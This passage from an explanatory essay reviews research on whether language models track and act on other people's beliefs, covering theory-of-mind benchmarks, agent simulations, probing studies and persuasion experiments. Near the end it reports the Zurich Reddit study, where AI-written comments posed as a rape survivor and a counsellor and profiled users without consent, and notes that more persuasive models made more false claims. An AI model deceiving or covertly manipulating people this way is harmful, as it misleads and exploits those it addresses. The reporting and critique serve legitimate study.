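We can't tell from the data how selective the agents were, because Moltbook's archive, like archives of human posts, doesn't record which posts an agent read and skipped. Some agents clearly weren't selective, including one that commented 1,002 times on a single post. The researchers couldn't see the agents' prompts, so an agent that comments on everything may be following its instructions. A comment that would fit under any post is also poor evidence that its writer considered the post's author.

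### Replying to somebody in particular

An experiment with simulated networks more directly indicates whether an agent's behavior depends on who it is replying to. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) used the biographies and past posts of real Moltbook agents as personas for several open models. On its turn, an agent saw a ranked feed, a list of the accounts it had interacted with most, and any replies it had received. It could open posts or end its turn without posting or commenting.

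The researchers rotated the models among the personas to separate the effect of the model from that of the persona. In networks with four different models, the model that wrote an agent's posts explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments those posts received, while the agent's persona explained 5.6%. The persona estimate predicted worse than the overall average would have when tested on data held back from the calculation.

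Posts by gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in most of the networks. In matched comparisons, the same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral Small than on gpt-oss-20b. Nobody told the agents which model was behind an account. They apparently reacted to how the posts were written, since word use alone identified the model with 92% accuracy.

This suggests that replies depended more on a generally appealing writing style than on anything about the supposed person. But the totals combine comments from all agents, so they could hide individual preferences. If one agent always answered a certain account and another always avoided it, the two would cancel out. A better test would show an agent the same post several times, changing only what it is told about the author. An agent with some model of the author should be more likely to answer a provocative question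 from a friend who likes to argue than the same question from a stranger looking for a fight.

An assistant in a group chat faces a similar decision whenever somebody writes a message. Suppose that a welcome remark has benefit *b*, an unwelcome one has cost *c*, and the chance that the group will welcome the remark is *p*. The assistant should speak only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

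If an unwelcome interruption does three times as much harm as a useful remark does good, the assistant should reply only when it is more than 75% sure that its remark will be welcome. It can roughly estimate *p* from general cues, such as whether somebody has asked a question and nobody has answered. But a correction that one group would appreciate could ruin another group's joke, so a good estimate also requires knowing something about the people in the conversation.

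On X, users mostly decide when the chatbot Grok replies, by calling on it. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 such exchanges. Users called on Grok a median of about five hours after a conversation started, and most did so only once. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Many of the users who asked may have read the answer, found what they wanted and left. An assistant that tried to learn from visible reactions when to speak could easily mistake their silence for disapproval.

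## Tests of whether models track what others believe

A regular commenter reacts to a post based on what she believes, even if she is wrong. Suppose last week's post contained a wrong figure, the author corrected it the day after she read it, and she never saw the correction. If the new draft uses the corrected figure, she may complain that the two posts contradict each other. A chatbot with both posts and the correction in its prompt will predict that complaint only if it takes into account that she missed the correction.

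Tracking what other people believe takes theory of mind, a term from a 1978 article in which Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) recounts this history and cites two requirements for a good test. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's, because otherwise the test-taker can simply report their own. The test must also be impossible to pass by doing something easier than theory of mind. Test designers can easily meet the first requirement, so most of the dispute about language models is over whether they pass by an easier route.

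Psychologists disagree about how people work out what others believe. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes three main accounts. People may hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work, they may imagine themselves in the other person's place, or the brain may contain a specialised module. Imagining yourself in somebody's place works best when that person resembles you, so a chatbot's own reactions are a poor guide to how a bad-tempered regular would react to a post.

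### A bag of popcorn

The standard test is the *false-belief task*, which involves predicting what someone with a false belief will think or do. In one version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The test question is what she believes is in the bag.

To answer, you have to set aside what the bag contains and consider what Sam knows. She has only the label, and no reason to doubt it, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. Someone who doesn't distinguish her beliefs from their own will say popcorn. Children usually start to get such questions right around age four.

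In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed one detail of the story by making the bag transparent. Sam still reads the label, which says "chocolate", but she can now see the popcorn, so she believes the bag contains popcorn. The wording is otherwise nearly the same, and a model that has learned to answer such stories with whatever is on the label will get this one wrong. In another variant, a friend whom Sam trusts has told her what is inside. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) explains that the friend's word should override the label because it is more credible.

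| Version of the story | What Sam has to go on | What she believes is inside |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The label | Chocolate |
| The bag is transparent | The label and the sight of popcorn | Popcorn |
| A trusted friend has told her the contents | The label and her friend's word | Popcorn |
| She filled the bag herself | The label and her own memory | Popcorn |

The bag contains popcorn in all four versions, so a model that always reports what is in the bag would get three right without considering Sam. A fair test therefore needs both the original and the altered versions.

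In other false-belief tasks, somebody moves an object. In an example from *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia puts them in a drawer while he is out. Tom will look in the bowl first. *Second-order* tasks ask what one person thinks another believes, such as where Mia expects Tom to look. Online arguments often involve second-order beliefs. For example, the regular may be rude partly because she thinks the author believes she is stupid.

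### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski released the first version of a paper claiming that large models could pass false-belief tasks. The published version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used 40 new tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them by hand so that models could not have memorised them, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

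Each task had eight versions: a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed copy of each of these four. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight right. A model guessing between two answers would do this about once in 256 tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

Ullman replied within weeks of the first version, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. GPT-3.5 passed the original popcorn story, but when the bag was transparent, it still said Sam believed the label. It also failed other simple variants. Ullman argued that a system that understood why Sam is wrong in the original story would notice when that reason no longer applied.

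A language model might fail the transparent-bag story because it has never seen such a bag, but that doesn't explain failures on the version with the trusted friend, which doesn't require picturing the scene. Kosinski's true-belief stories are a better answer to Ullman, because a model that always gives the false-belief answer fails them. But a model can pass three kinds of control story and still fail a fourth, so they don't fully settle the matter.

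Shapira and colleagues gave models six kinds of task in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). The models showed some ability, but it was far from robust, and they struggled with stories designed to defeat shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people asking. *ToMBench* (2024) uses the horse's name for the worry that models rely on accidental patterns in the wording of a test.

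In the same year, Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble with *faux pas*, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a guest might tell his host that the cake is dreadful, not knowing that she baked it. To recognise the faux pas, a reader has to infer that he didn't know.

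GPT-4 struggled with the faux pas test mostly because it wouldn't commit to an answer. Its responses identified the remark as hurtful but left open whether the speaker knew, because the story didn't state it. It did much better when the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. Faux pas was the only test where Llama 2 outperformed people, but follow-up tests suggested that its high score was misleading because it was biased towards answering that speakers didn't know.

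A chatbot helping the author could plausibly make either error. It might say that it can't tell whether the regular saw last week's correction, even though her comments make it fairly obvious that she didn't. Asking which is more likely may get a more useful answer.

### Altered stories and reasoning models

*Reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, avoid many of the errors that earlier models made. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. All of them passed the ordinary false-belief tasks about moved objects, and they also passed the second-order versions, apart from one error by Grok. In 2023, a team led by Max van Duijn found that most models did worse than children aged 7 to 10 on some of these tests.

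The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had been trained on the originals. In one, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer. With reasoning on, it got all eight of the altered labelled-container stories right. The other reasoning models earned full or half marks on all eight, except for one story that GPT-5 failed. Alterations like Sam's transparent bag therefore probably no longer give reasoning models much trouble.

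Models still did poorly on two variations of the stories about moved objects, one with transparent containers and one with the object placed *on* something instead of inside it. No model got full marks on any of the four stories with these changes, and the best result was GPT-5's half marks for the transparent containers.

In one of the stories Claude got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and goes out too, and then Adu comes home. Claude listed these events correctly, noted that Adu didn't know about the move, called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. But the flower is in plain view on the suitcase, so he would presumably see it as he came in.

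De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. That may be part of the explanation, but the same models seem to handle transparent containers when they are labelled, and Claude's reasoning suggests that it also recognised a famous puzzle and stopped checking the details. It is also debatable whether the answer is wrong, because Adu might glance at the chest first out of habit. Human scores on these stories would have helped to settle this, but the researchers report none.

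### Too many false beliefs

A model can also become too prone to predicting that people are mistaken. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi, a collection of stories about moved objects. The questions cover both characters with outdated beliefs and characters with correct ones.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
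|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief stories but made more errors on true-belief ones, so its average score hardly changed. A test containing only false beliefs would have shown a large improvement. If each false-belief story were paired with a true-belief one and a model had to get both right, o3-mini could score at most 62.5% at low effort and 28.5% at high effort.

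The larger o1 did improve on true beliefs with more reasoning effort, so reasoning does not inevitably have this effect. Both models are old, but the error is worth checking for in newer ones, because a chatbot that makes it might treat the regular as having missed the correction even if she had commented under it.

Kim and colleagues also used FANToM, a test closer to an online discussion, in which characters join and leave a conversation and the model must work out who knows what. Under the strictest scoring, which requires a correct answer to every question about a conversation, o1-preview scored 44.4%, DeepSeek R1 37.9% and GPT-4o 11.1%. Someone who uses a chatbot to follow a long comment thread needs this consistency, because one mistake about who has read what can make the prediction wrong.

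### Where models stood in 2026

The broadest recent test is CogToM, a set of 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English that Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) built from 46 kinds of psychological task. They tested 22 models, from Llama 2 (2023), which scored 45–55%, to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max (late 2025), which exceeded 80%. Most questions from older kinds of task are now so easy that the average model gets 90–100% of them right.

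The remaining errors are unevenly spread. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about people hiding their emotions but 62% on See-Know, which tests whether the model links what someone has perceived with what they know. Children usually master See-Know before they understand hidden emotions. Accuracy on second-order false beliefs was about 15 points lower than on first-order ones. Ambiguous stories may explain some of that gap. The two human annotators agreed on 72% of the second-order questions, compared with 96% for the simpler stories about moved objects.

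Models did worst at working out what a scene looks like from someone else's position. The median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the models made a consistent mistake, perhaps by describing their own view of the scene. However, the category has only two kinds of task, and the researchers produced one of them by changing the nouns in five template scenes. A model that misreads one template will fail many questions in the same way.

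Models also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, which probably lowered the newest models' scores. GPT-5.1, however, may have had an advantage because it wrote most of the stories and proposed the original answers. Human annotators checked those answers, and the researchers revised or discarded questions where the annotators disagreed with GPT-5.1.

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) makes comparisons between old and new models look less reliable. The researchers gave 12 models 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks and accepted only a choice of option as the answer. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 81.5% on the questions from CogToM, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 78.1%. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly higher, with 71.6% against 70.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

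GPT-3.5 is probably not as good as a 2026 model at understanding people, despite its CogToM score. Memorisation can't explain that score, since the benchmark appeared more than two years after the model. Perhaps quick associations are enough to answer many of the questions, and the newer model gains little when it can't reason before answering. Something unusual in the setup might also explain the result, as GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o-mini too. GPT-5.6-Luna led on deeply nested beliefs, by 64.9% to 55.8%, but on only 154 questions. Chung and colleagues tested no model from Anthropic or Google.

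### Games against an opponent

Games can test belief tracking without a written story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026), 251 people and 2,099 separate runs of language models played against computer opponents. *Mentalization* here means inferring what others believe and intend to guide one's own choices.

In the inspection game, the player acts as an employee and decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while the employer simultaneously decides whether to inspect. The player earns more by anticipating the employer, but the employer also adapts to the player. The researchers tested some models with both an ordinary prompt and one that made the model predict the employer's choice before making its own.

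| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4.1 that had to predict the employer's move did about as well as people, while all the others did significantly worse. Having to predict raised Gemini's payoff by more than half even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin flip, so the gain must have come from something other than predicting correctly. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so having to predict may have helped partly by making the model less repetitive.

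The other game was rock-paper-scissors, against opponents that reasoned at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adapted to the more sophisticated opponents and outperformed people, though the comparison was somewhat unfair because people had three seconds for each choice. The result shows that GPT-5 can do more than answer familiar story questions. The researchers collected the model data between August and October 2025, so even this study doesn't include the latest systems.

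*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordination game in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, was nearly perfect in two conditions but struggled when neither player knew anything about the other.

### What a pass means

Rocca and colleagues also make the usual argument against story tests, which is that models have trained on many similar stories and may answer from the structure and wording without working out what anybody believes. Claude's phrase "classic false belief task" shows that models recognise the format. If the story is new, a model can't recall the exact answer, but it can still use a rule such as "people look where they left things".

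Control stories can rule out particular shortcuts. *On Emergent Social World Models* includes a story about a bus timetable printed before the departure time changed. The timetable is out of date, much like Tom's belief about his keys, but a model can follow the story without tracking anyone's beliefs. A model that does equally well on both stories may be good at keeping old and new information apart without having any special ability to understand minds. Keeping track of what changed might be enough to predict what the regular will say about the corrected figure, but it would help less in predicting whether she suspects the author of hiding the mistake.

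Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) that researchers disagree partly because they haven't decided whether to look for a model that gives the same answers as people or one that reaches them by the same kind of computation. A model could give the same answers through a different computation. Sohail and colleagues accept this point, and compared several mathematical models of the players' decisions instead of relying on payoffs. People's choices best fitted a model in which players consider how their own actions will change the opponent's expectations.

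How a chatbot gets its answers matters even to an author who only wants correct predictions, because the method affects which new cases it will get wrong. A rule that works for a hundred stories about cupboards and boxes may fail when a regular reader has skimmed the post, read a hostile summary of it elsewhere, or forgotten what she said last month.

To predict a person's reaction, a model also has to predict their mistakes. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models predicted how ordinary people would do on a false-belief task. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. While she is away, her sister moves it to a red container, then rearranges the containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Between 59% and 71% of people's answers favoured the blue container, while GPT-5 predicted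 80–85%.

People who know where the violin is find it hard to ignore that knowledge, but this difficulty came up in only 15–21% of GPT-5's reasoning traces. Instead, 46–62% included research findings, such as a claim that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those findings usually come from simpler tasks with two containers. GPT-5 was therefore partly drawing on the psychology literature, and it overestimated how well people reason, much as digital twins did in the survey experiments. A simulated regular may likewise keep track of who knows what better than the real one.

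Riemer and colleagues go further in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024), arguing that current language models don't reason consistently from one question to the next. When a person correctly answers a question about Sam's belief, we assume that they would use the same understanding in other questions and in their own behaviour. On the paper's view, researchers can't assume this of the models, so correct predictions about a character are weak evidence that a model would respond sensibly to that character. The criticism is strong against claims about models' general abilities, but weaker against a test that closely resembles the intended use, such as predicting the regular's real comments on old posts.

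### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal state, or *activations*. They usually use a *probe*, a simple classifier like the one Andreas used to identify the type of author from a network's activations. If a probe can use the activations after the popcorn story to predict whether Sam expects popcorn or chocolate, and this also works on stories the probe wasn't trained on, then the model contains information about her belief. The model might not use that information, so *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats interventions as an important check. Researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

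The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which probes of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B could distinguish what a character believed from what was true. Altering the corresponding activations changed the models' scores on theory-of-mind tasks. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes could also read beliefs from models that process both images and text.

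In another experiment from the *Proceedings*, shifting the activations of the small model Gemma-3-4B in a chosen direction raised its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. It still got more than half of the questions wrong, but the improvement suggests that the model contained some relevant information it wasn't using well.

Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In their stories, two characters each act on a different object, such as Bob filling a bottle with beer and Carla filling a cup with coffee. The researchers swapped parts of the model's activations between stories to find which parts controlled the answer.

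They found that Llama-3-70B marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses the marks for Bob and the bottle to find the mark for the matching drink, which it uses to retrieve the word "beer". When told that Bob can see Carla, the model also links the two, which lets it include her action in what Bob knows. This is more than guessing from familiar wording, and it resembles the step in the popcorn task where you consider what evidence Sam has. But the stories are very simple, and a model could use this mechanism for them and still use rougher methods for a real argument.

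*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) examines how models keep a character's belief apart from the truth. In its stories, an object has one colour in reality and another in somebody's mind. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The paper argues that these models hold believed and real colours in the same kind of internal slot, not in separate stores, and select between them according to the question.

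When a question mentioned neither belief nor reality, the models defaulted to the real colour. Larger chatbots may do this less often. A request to predict the regular's comment doesn't mention her beliefs either, so as a precaution, the author's prompt should say which posts and corrections she has probably seen, and ask what she thinks is true before asking what she would write.

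## Tests of whether models act on what others believe

A chatbot might correctly say that a regular reader never saw last week's correction, then predict a comment that only someone who had seen it would write. Psychologists call working out what someone believes *explicit* theory of mind, and using that to predict or influence what they do *applied* theory of mind. An author who wants a chatbot to predict a comment needs it to do both.

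### The mouldy Pringles

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested the two abilities on the same stories. They had language models write the stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
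- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The story doesn't include what Mary can see, so the model has to infer that she can't see into a closed can. It should then conclude that she will pay and that paying is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
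| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character didn't know about the problem, but it was wrong about what they would do more than a third of the time. The judgement scores far below 50% suggest that models were making a consistent mistake rather than guessing. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control instead of offering to help carry the box, as if the neighbour knew about the snake.

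Reasoning models have narrowed this gap but not closed it, and progress hasn't been steady. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 20 points lower on behaviour than o1-preview, which is almost a year older. Raising o1's reasoning effort improved its behaviour score by only 1.4 points. GPT-5 is the newest model Gu and colleagues tested, so a 2026 frontier model could do considerably better.

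Prompting the models to consider what a character was aware of helped much more than asking them to reason step by step. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, its behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score only to 62.8%, but adding an instruction to consider what each person is or isn't aware of raised it to 87.4%. The models could evidently take the character's ignorance into account, but often didn't unless the prompt drew attention to it.

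However, the main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that assumed everyone was ignorant would get a perfect score. The prompts could have improved scores partly by pushing models towards that assumption, as extra reasoning seems to have done with o3-mini on ToMi. Stories in which Mary can see the mould would help to rule this out.

The human comparison covers only 50 of the stories. Crowdworkers' accuracy fell much less than the models' from the awareness question to the other two.

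### From a state of mind to the next line

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations, which are closer to a comment thread. They came from counselling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In the first task, a model read part of a conversation and chose the best of four descriptions of what one speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how much they trusted the other person. In the second, the model saw only a description of the speaker's state of mind and chose what happened next from four options.

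The table gives the range of scores across the three kinds of conversation. Guessing would score 25% on either task.

| Model | Inferring the state of mind | Forecasting the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95–98% | 18–29% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |

Gemini 3 Pro is an exception and does both tasks well. The other models' failure is harder to interpret. A model that scores 10% when random guessing would score 25% must favor some of the wrong options over the right one. GPT-4o wrote those wrong options to resemble the real continuation, and they may have fitted the description better than what the person actually said. When the researchers replaced them with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's scores rose to 62–95%.

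The task may also be somewhat unnatural. The researchers dropped nearly half of the forecasting questions after human checkers reviewed them, which suggests that the same state of mind often fits several continuations. Models also did better as the researchers restored more of the conversation. An author would normally give a chatbot the draft and the regular's comments rather than a description of her mood and aims alone.

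Yadav and colleagues base their claim of a "stark human-AI capability gap" on only two people's answers to 20 questions. A professional counsellor got all 20 right, and one of the researchers got 16, the same score as Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers then gave Gemini's written reasoning to two weaker models, with references to the answer options masked. One model's score on the counselling conversations rose from 6% to 60% and the other's from 7% to 49%, while GPT-5's reasoning barely helped either model. Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemini has a transferable method for forecasting. But the masked text still included Gemini's reasons for rejecting particular options, so the weaker models may only have had to follow that reasoning to the answer.

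### Asking before persuading

In these two tests, the model learns about the other person by reading, but in conversation it may have to ask. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this with a persuasion game in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, which defines *planning theory of mind* as the ability to influence someone's mental states to bring about a desired action.

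The player and a target each have their own preferences among three proposals. The player knows all the facts about the proposals, but the target doesn't know four of them. The player can reveal facts but can't lie, and wins if the target chooses the player's favourite.

In one game, the player wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The target dislikes fast development, so the player should reveal that A slows development and C speeds it up. If the player also reveals the facts about B, the target will choose B. The researchers designed every game so that a player loses by revealing everything or by talking only about their own favourite.

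The target was a scripted program that always made the rational choice given what it had been told, and it answered honestly if asked what it knew or wanted. Players could see this information from the start in one version of the game, but had to ask for it in the other. The researchers ran about 200 games of each version with 124 people, and a similar number with each model.

When the information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When players had to ask for it, people won 29%, 11 points more than o1-preview. The model's win rate in that version was not significantly above the 10% that the researchers set as a generous allowance for luck.

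The models often failed because they didn't ask what the target knew and wanted. People asked about all of this in about 40% of games, even when the answers were already on the screen, while no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview was good at using the target's beliefs and preferences but poor at finding them out, which is a different weakness from the one in the Pringles stories.

People weren't very good at the game either. Some never won in five attempts while others won almost every time, and seeing the target's preferences didn't significantly help them. The game may therefore measure patience with a complicated puzzle as well as social skill. o1-preview was released in September 2024, and a newer model may well have learned to ask more questions.

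### Arranging what people see

A model can also change what someone believes without talking to them. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models control of a small simulated building and told them what each character should end up believing. In one example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, but she should believe the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. She doesn't see the last step, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room.

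The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Some involved a belief about somebody else's belief, and some required up to three such goals at once. For each task, the researchers also wrote an ordinary story in which the same beliefs arose and asked the models questions about it. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs |
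|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of these models at answering questions about beliefs and the worst at producing them. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but it produced the right beliefs in 74 tasks where it got at least one of the corresponding questions wrong. Scores on question-and-answer tests are therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with beliefs, because they can overstate or understate its ability.

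GPT-5 clearly beat the human participants, although there were only 40 of them, recruited online, and each did 15 tasks. They first had to pass two practice tasks, and they used a drag-and-drop display because people in a pilot did unexpectedly badly with text. The characters are also much simpler than real people. They go wherever the model sends them, notice everything in the room, and never guess at what they haven't seen. A regular commenter, by contrast, may skim half a post and guess the rest from the title.

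### Picking the same word

In the July 2026 coordination game by Rocca and colleagues, two copies of the same model each play a person with a different job. They see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. The game is based on the idea of a *Schelling point*, an obvious choice that people make because each expects the other to think of it. For example, two people who want to meet in a city but can't contact each other might both go to the main railway station.

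In one example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It relates to both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon can't take the tailor's job into account, so the tailor has to adapt |
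| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

Each player also knows what the other has been told. If the players chose at random, both would pick the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6%.

Each of 14 models played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others chose it in about 20–30% of games in the second condition, and they usually failed because the tailor didn't allow for the surgeon's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost always failed, and Gemini also struggled. Prompting the models to think about what the other player knew helped, but most still succeeded in only 10–30% of games.

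In some failures, the model correctly stated what both players knew but then didn't use it, as in the Pringles stories. But Rocca and colleagues tested no people, so it isn't clear that a real tailor and surgeon would both pick "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, which may have made the expected answers easier for it to find. Most of the other models were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about frontier models from other companies.

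### Unannounced persuasion on Reddit

None of these tests involves changing a real person's mind, but researchers at the University of Zurich tried to do that between November 2024 and March 2025. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers posted about 1,700 comments written by language models, using accounts that posed as ordinary users.

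Some replies were generic, written from the post alone. For personalised replies, another model first estimated the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their history. The remaining replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

According to the researchers' draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), personalised replies earned a delta about 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies from the fine-tuned model 9%. Ordinary users' comments earned one about 3% of the time.

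The difference between personalised and generic replies is too small to show whether personalisation helped a little, made no difference or did slight harm. Even if all 1,700 comments had counted and the three groups had been the same size, the margin of error on that difference would be more than 4 percentage points. The models' advantage over ordinary users is much larger, but most of it can't have come from knowing about the poster, because the generic replies had it too.

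Some of that advantage may have come from lying. The accounts posed at various times as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Readers may well give personal testimony more weight than an argument from a stranger, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the false identities from the effect of the arguments.

Nobody on the forum had consented to take part or to have a model profile them. The researchers also broke the forum's rule that users must disclose AI-written comments. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, the researchers decided not to publish. The figures therefore come from a draft that never went through journal review.

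### What personal information adds

Other researchers have tested personalised persuasion on people who agreed to take part, with mixed results. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the researchers gave the opponent the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

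With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would move towards its side by about 81% compared with a human opponent who didn't have it. Without the information, the increase was about 21% and not statistically significant. This suggests that personalisation helped, but a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information would be stronger evidence than one significant result and one non-significant result.

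In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models. Personalisation helped only slightly, increasing the change in people's opinions by less than one percentage point on average. Further training to make the models persuasive increased their effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, although the more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

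The larger study gives the better estimate for political conversations because it had so many participants. The smaller study's result could still be right for its own setting, in which opponents debated assigned positions in a fixed format. But its estimates are much less precise, and the real benefit could be modest even though the benefit measured among its 900 participants was large.

There is a simple reason to expect the benefit to be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a blog's readers respond best to statistics and half to personal stories. The better kind of argument persuades 20% of readers and the other kind persuades 16%. An author who gives everybody statistics will persuade 18% overall. A model that could perfectly identify each reader's type would persuade 20%, and one that was right 60% of the time would persuade

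0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 16% = 18.4%

of them. The model has learned something real about its readers, but this adds only 0.4 percentage points. Personalisation can have a large effect only if people differ a lot in which arguments persuade them and the model has good information about those differences. A handful of demographic facts probably contains little of that information, just as demographics added little to the survey simulations.

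### Strangers and regulars

A small benefit from personalisation doesn't show that a model would be bad at predicting a particular person's reaction. Someone trying to persuade a reader can use an argument that works on most people, and may succeed without knowing anything about her. An author who has drafted a post has already chosen the argument and wants to know how that reader will respond to it. A chatbot that is very good at persuading people may therefore still be poor at predicting their reactions.

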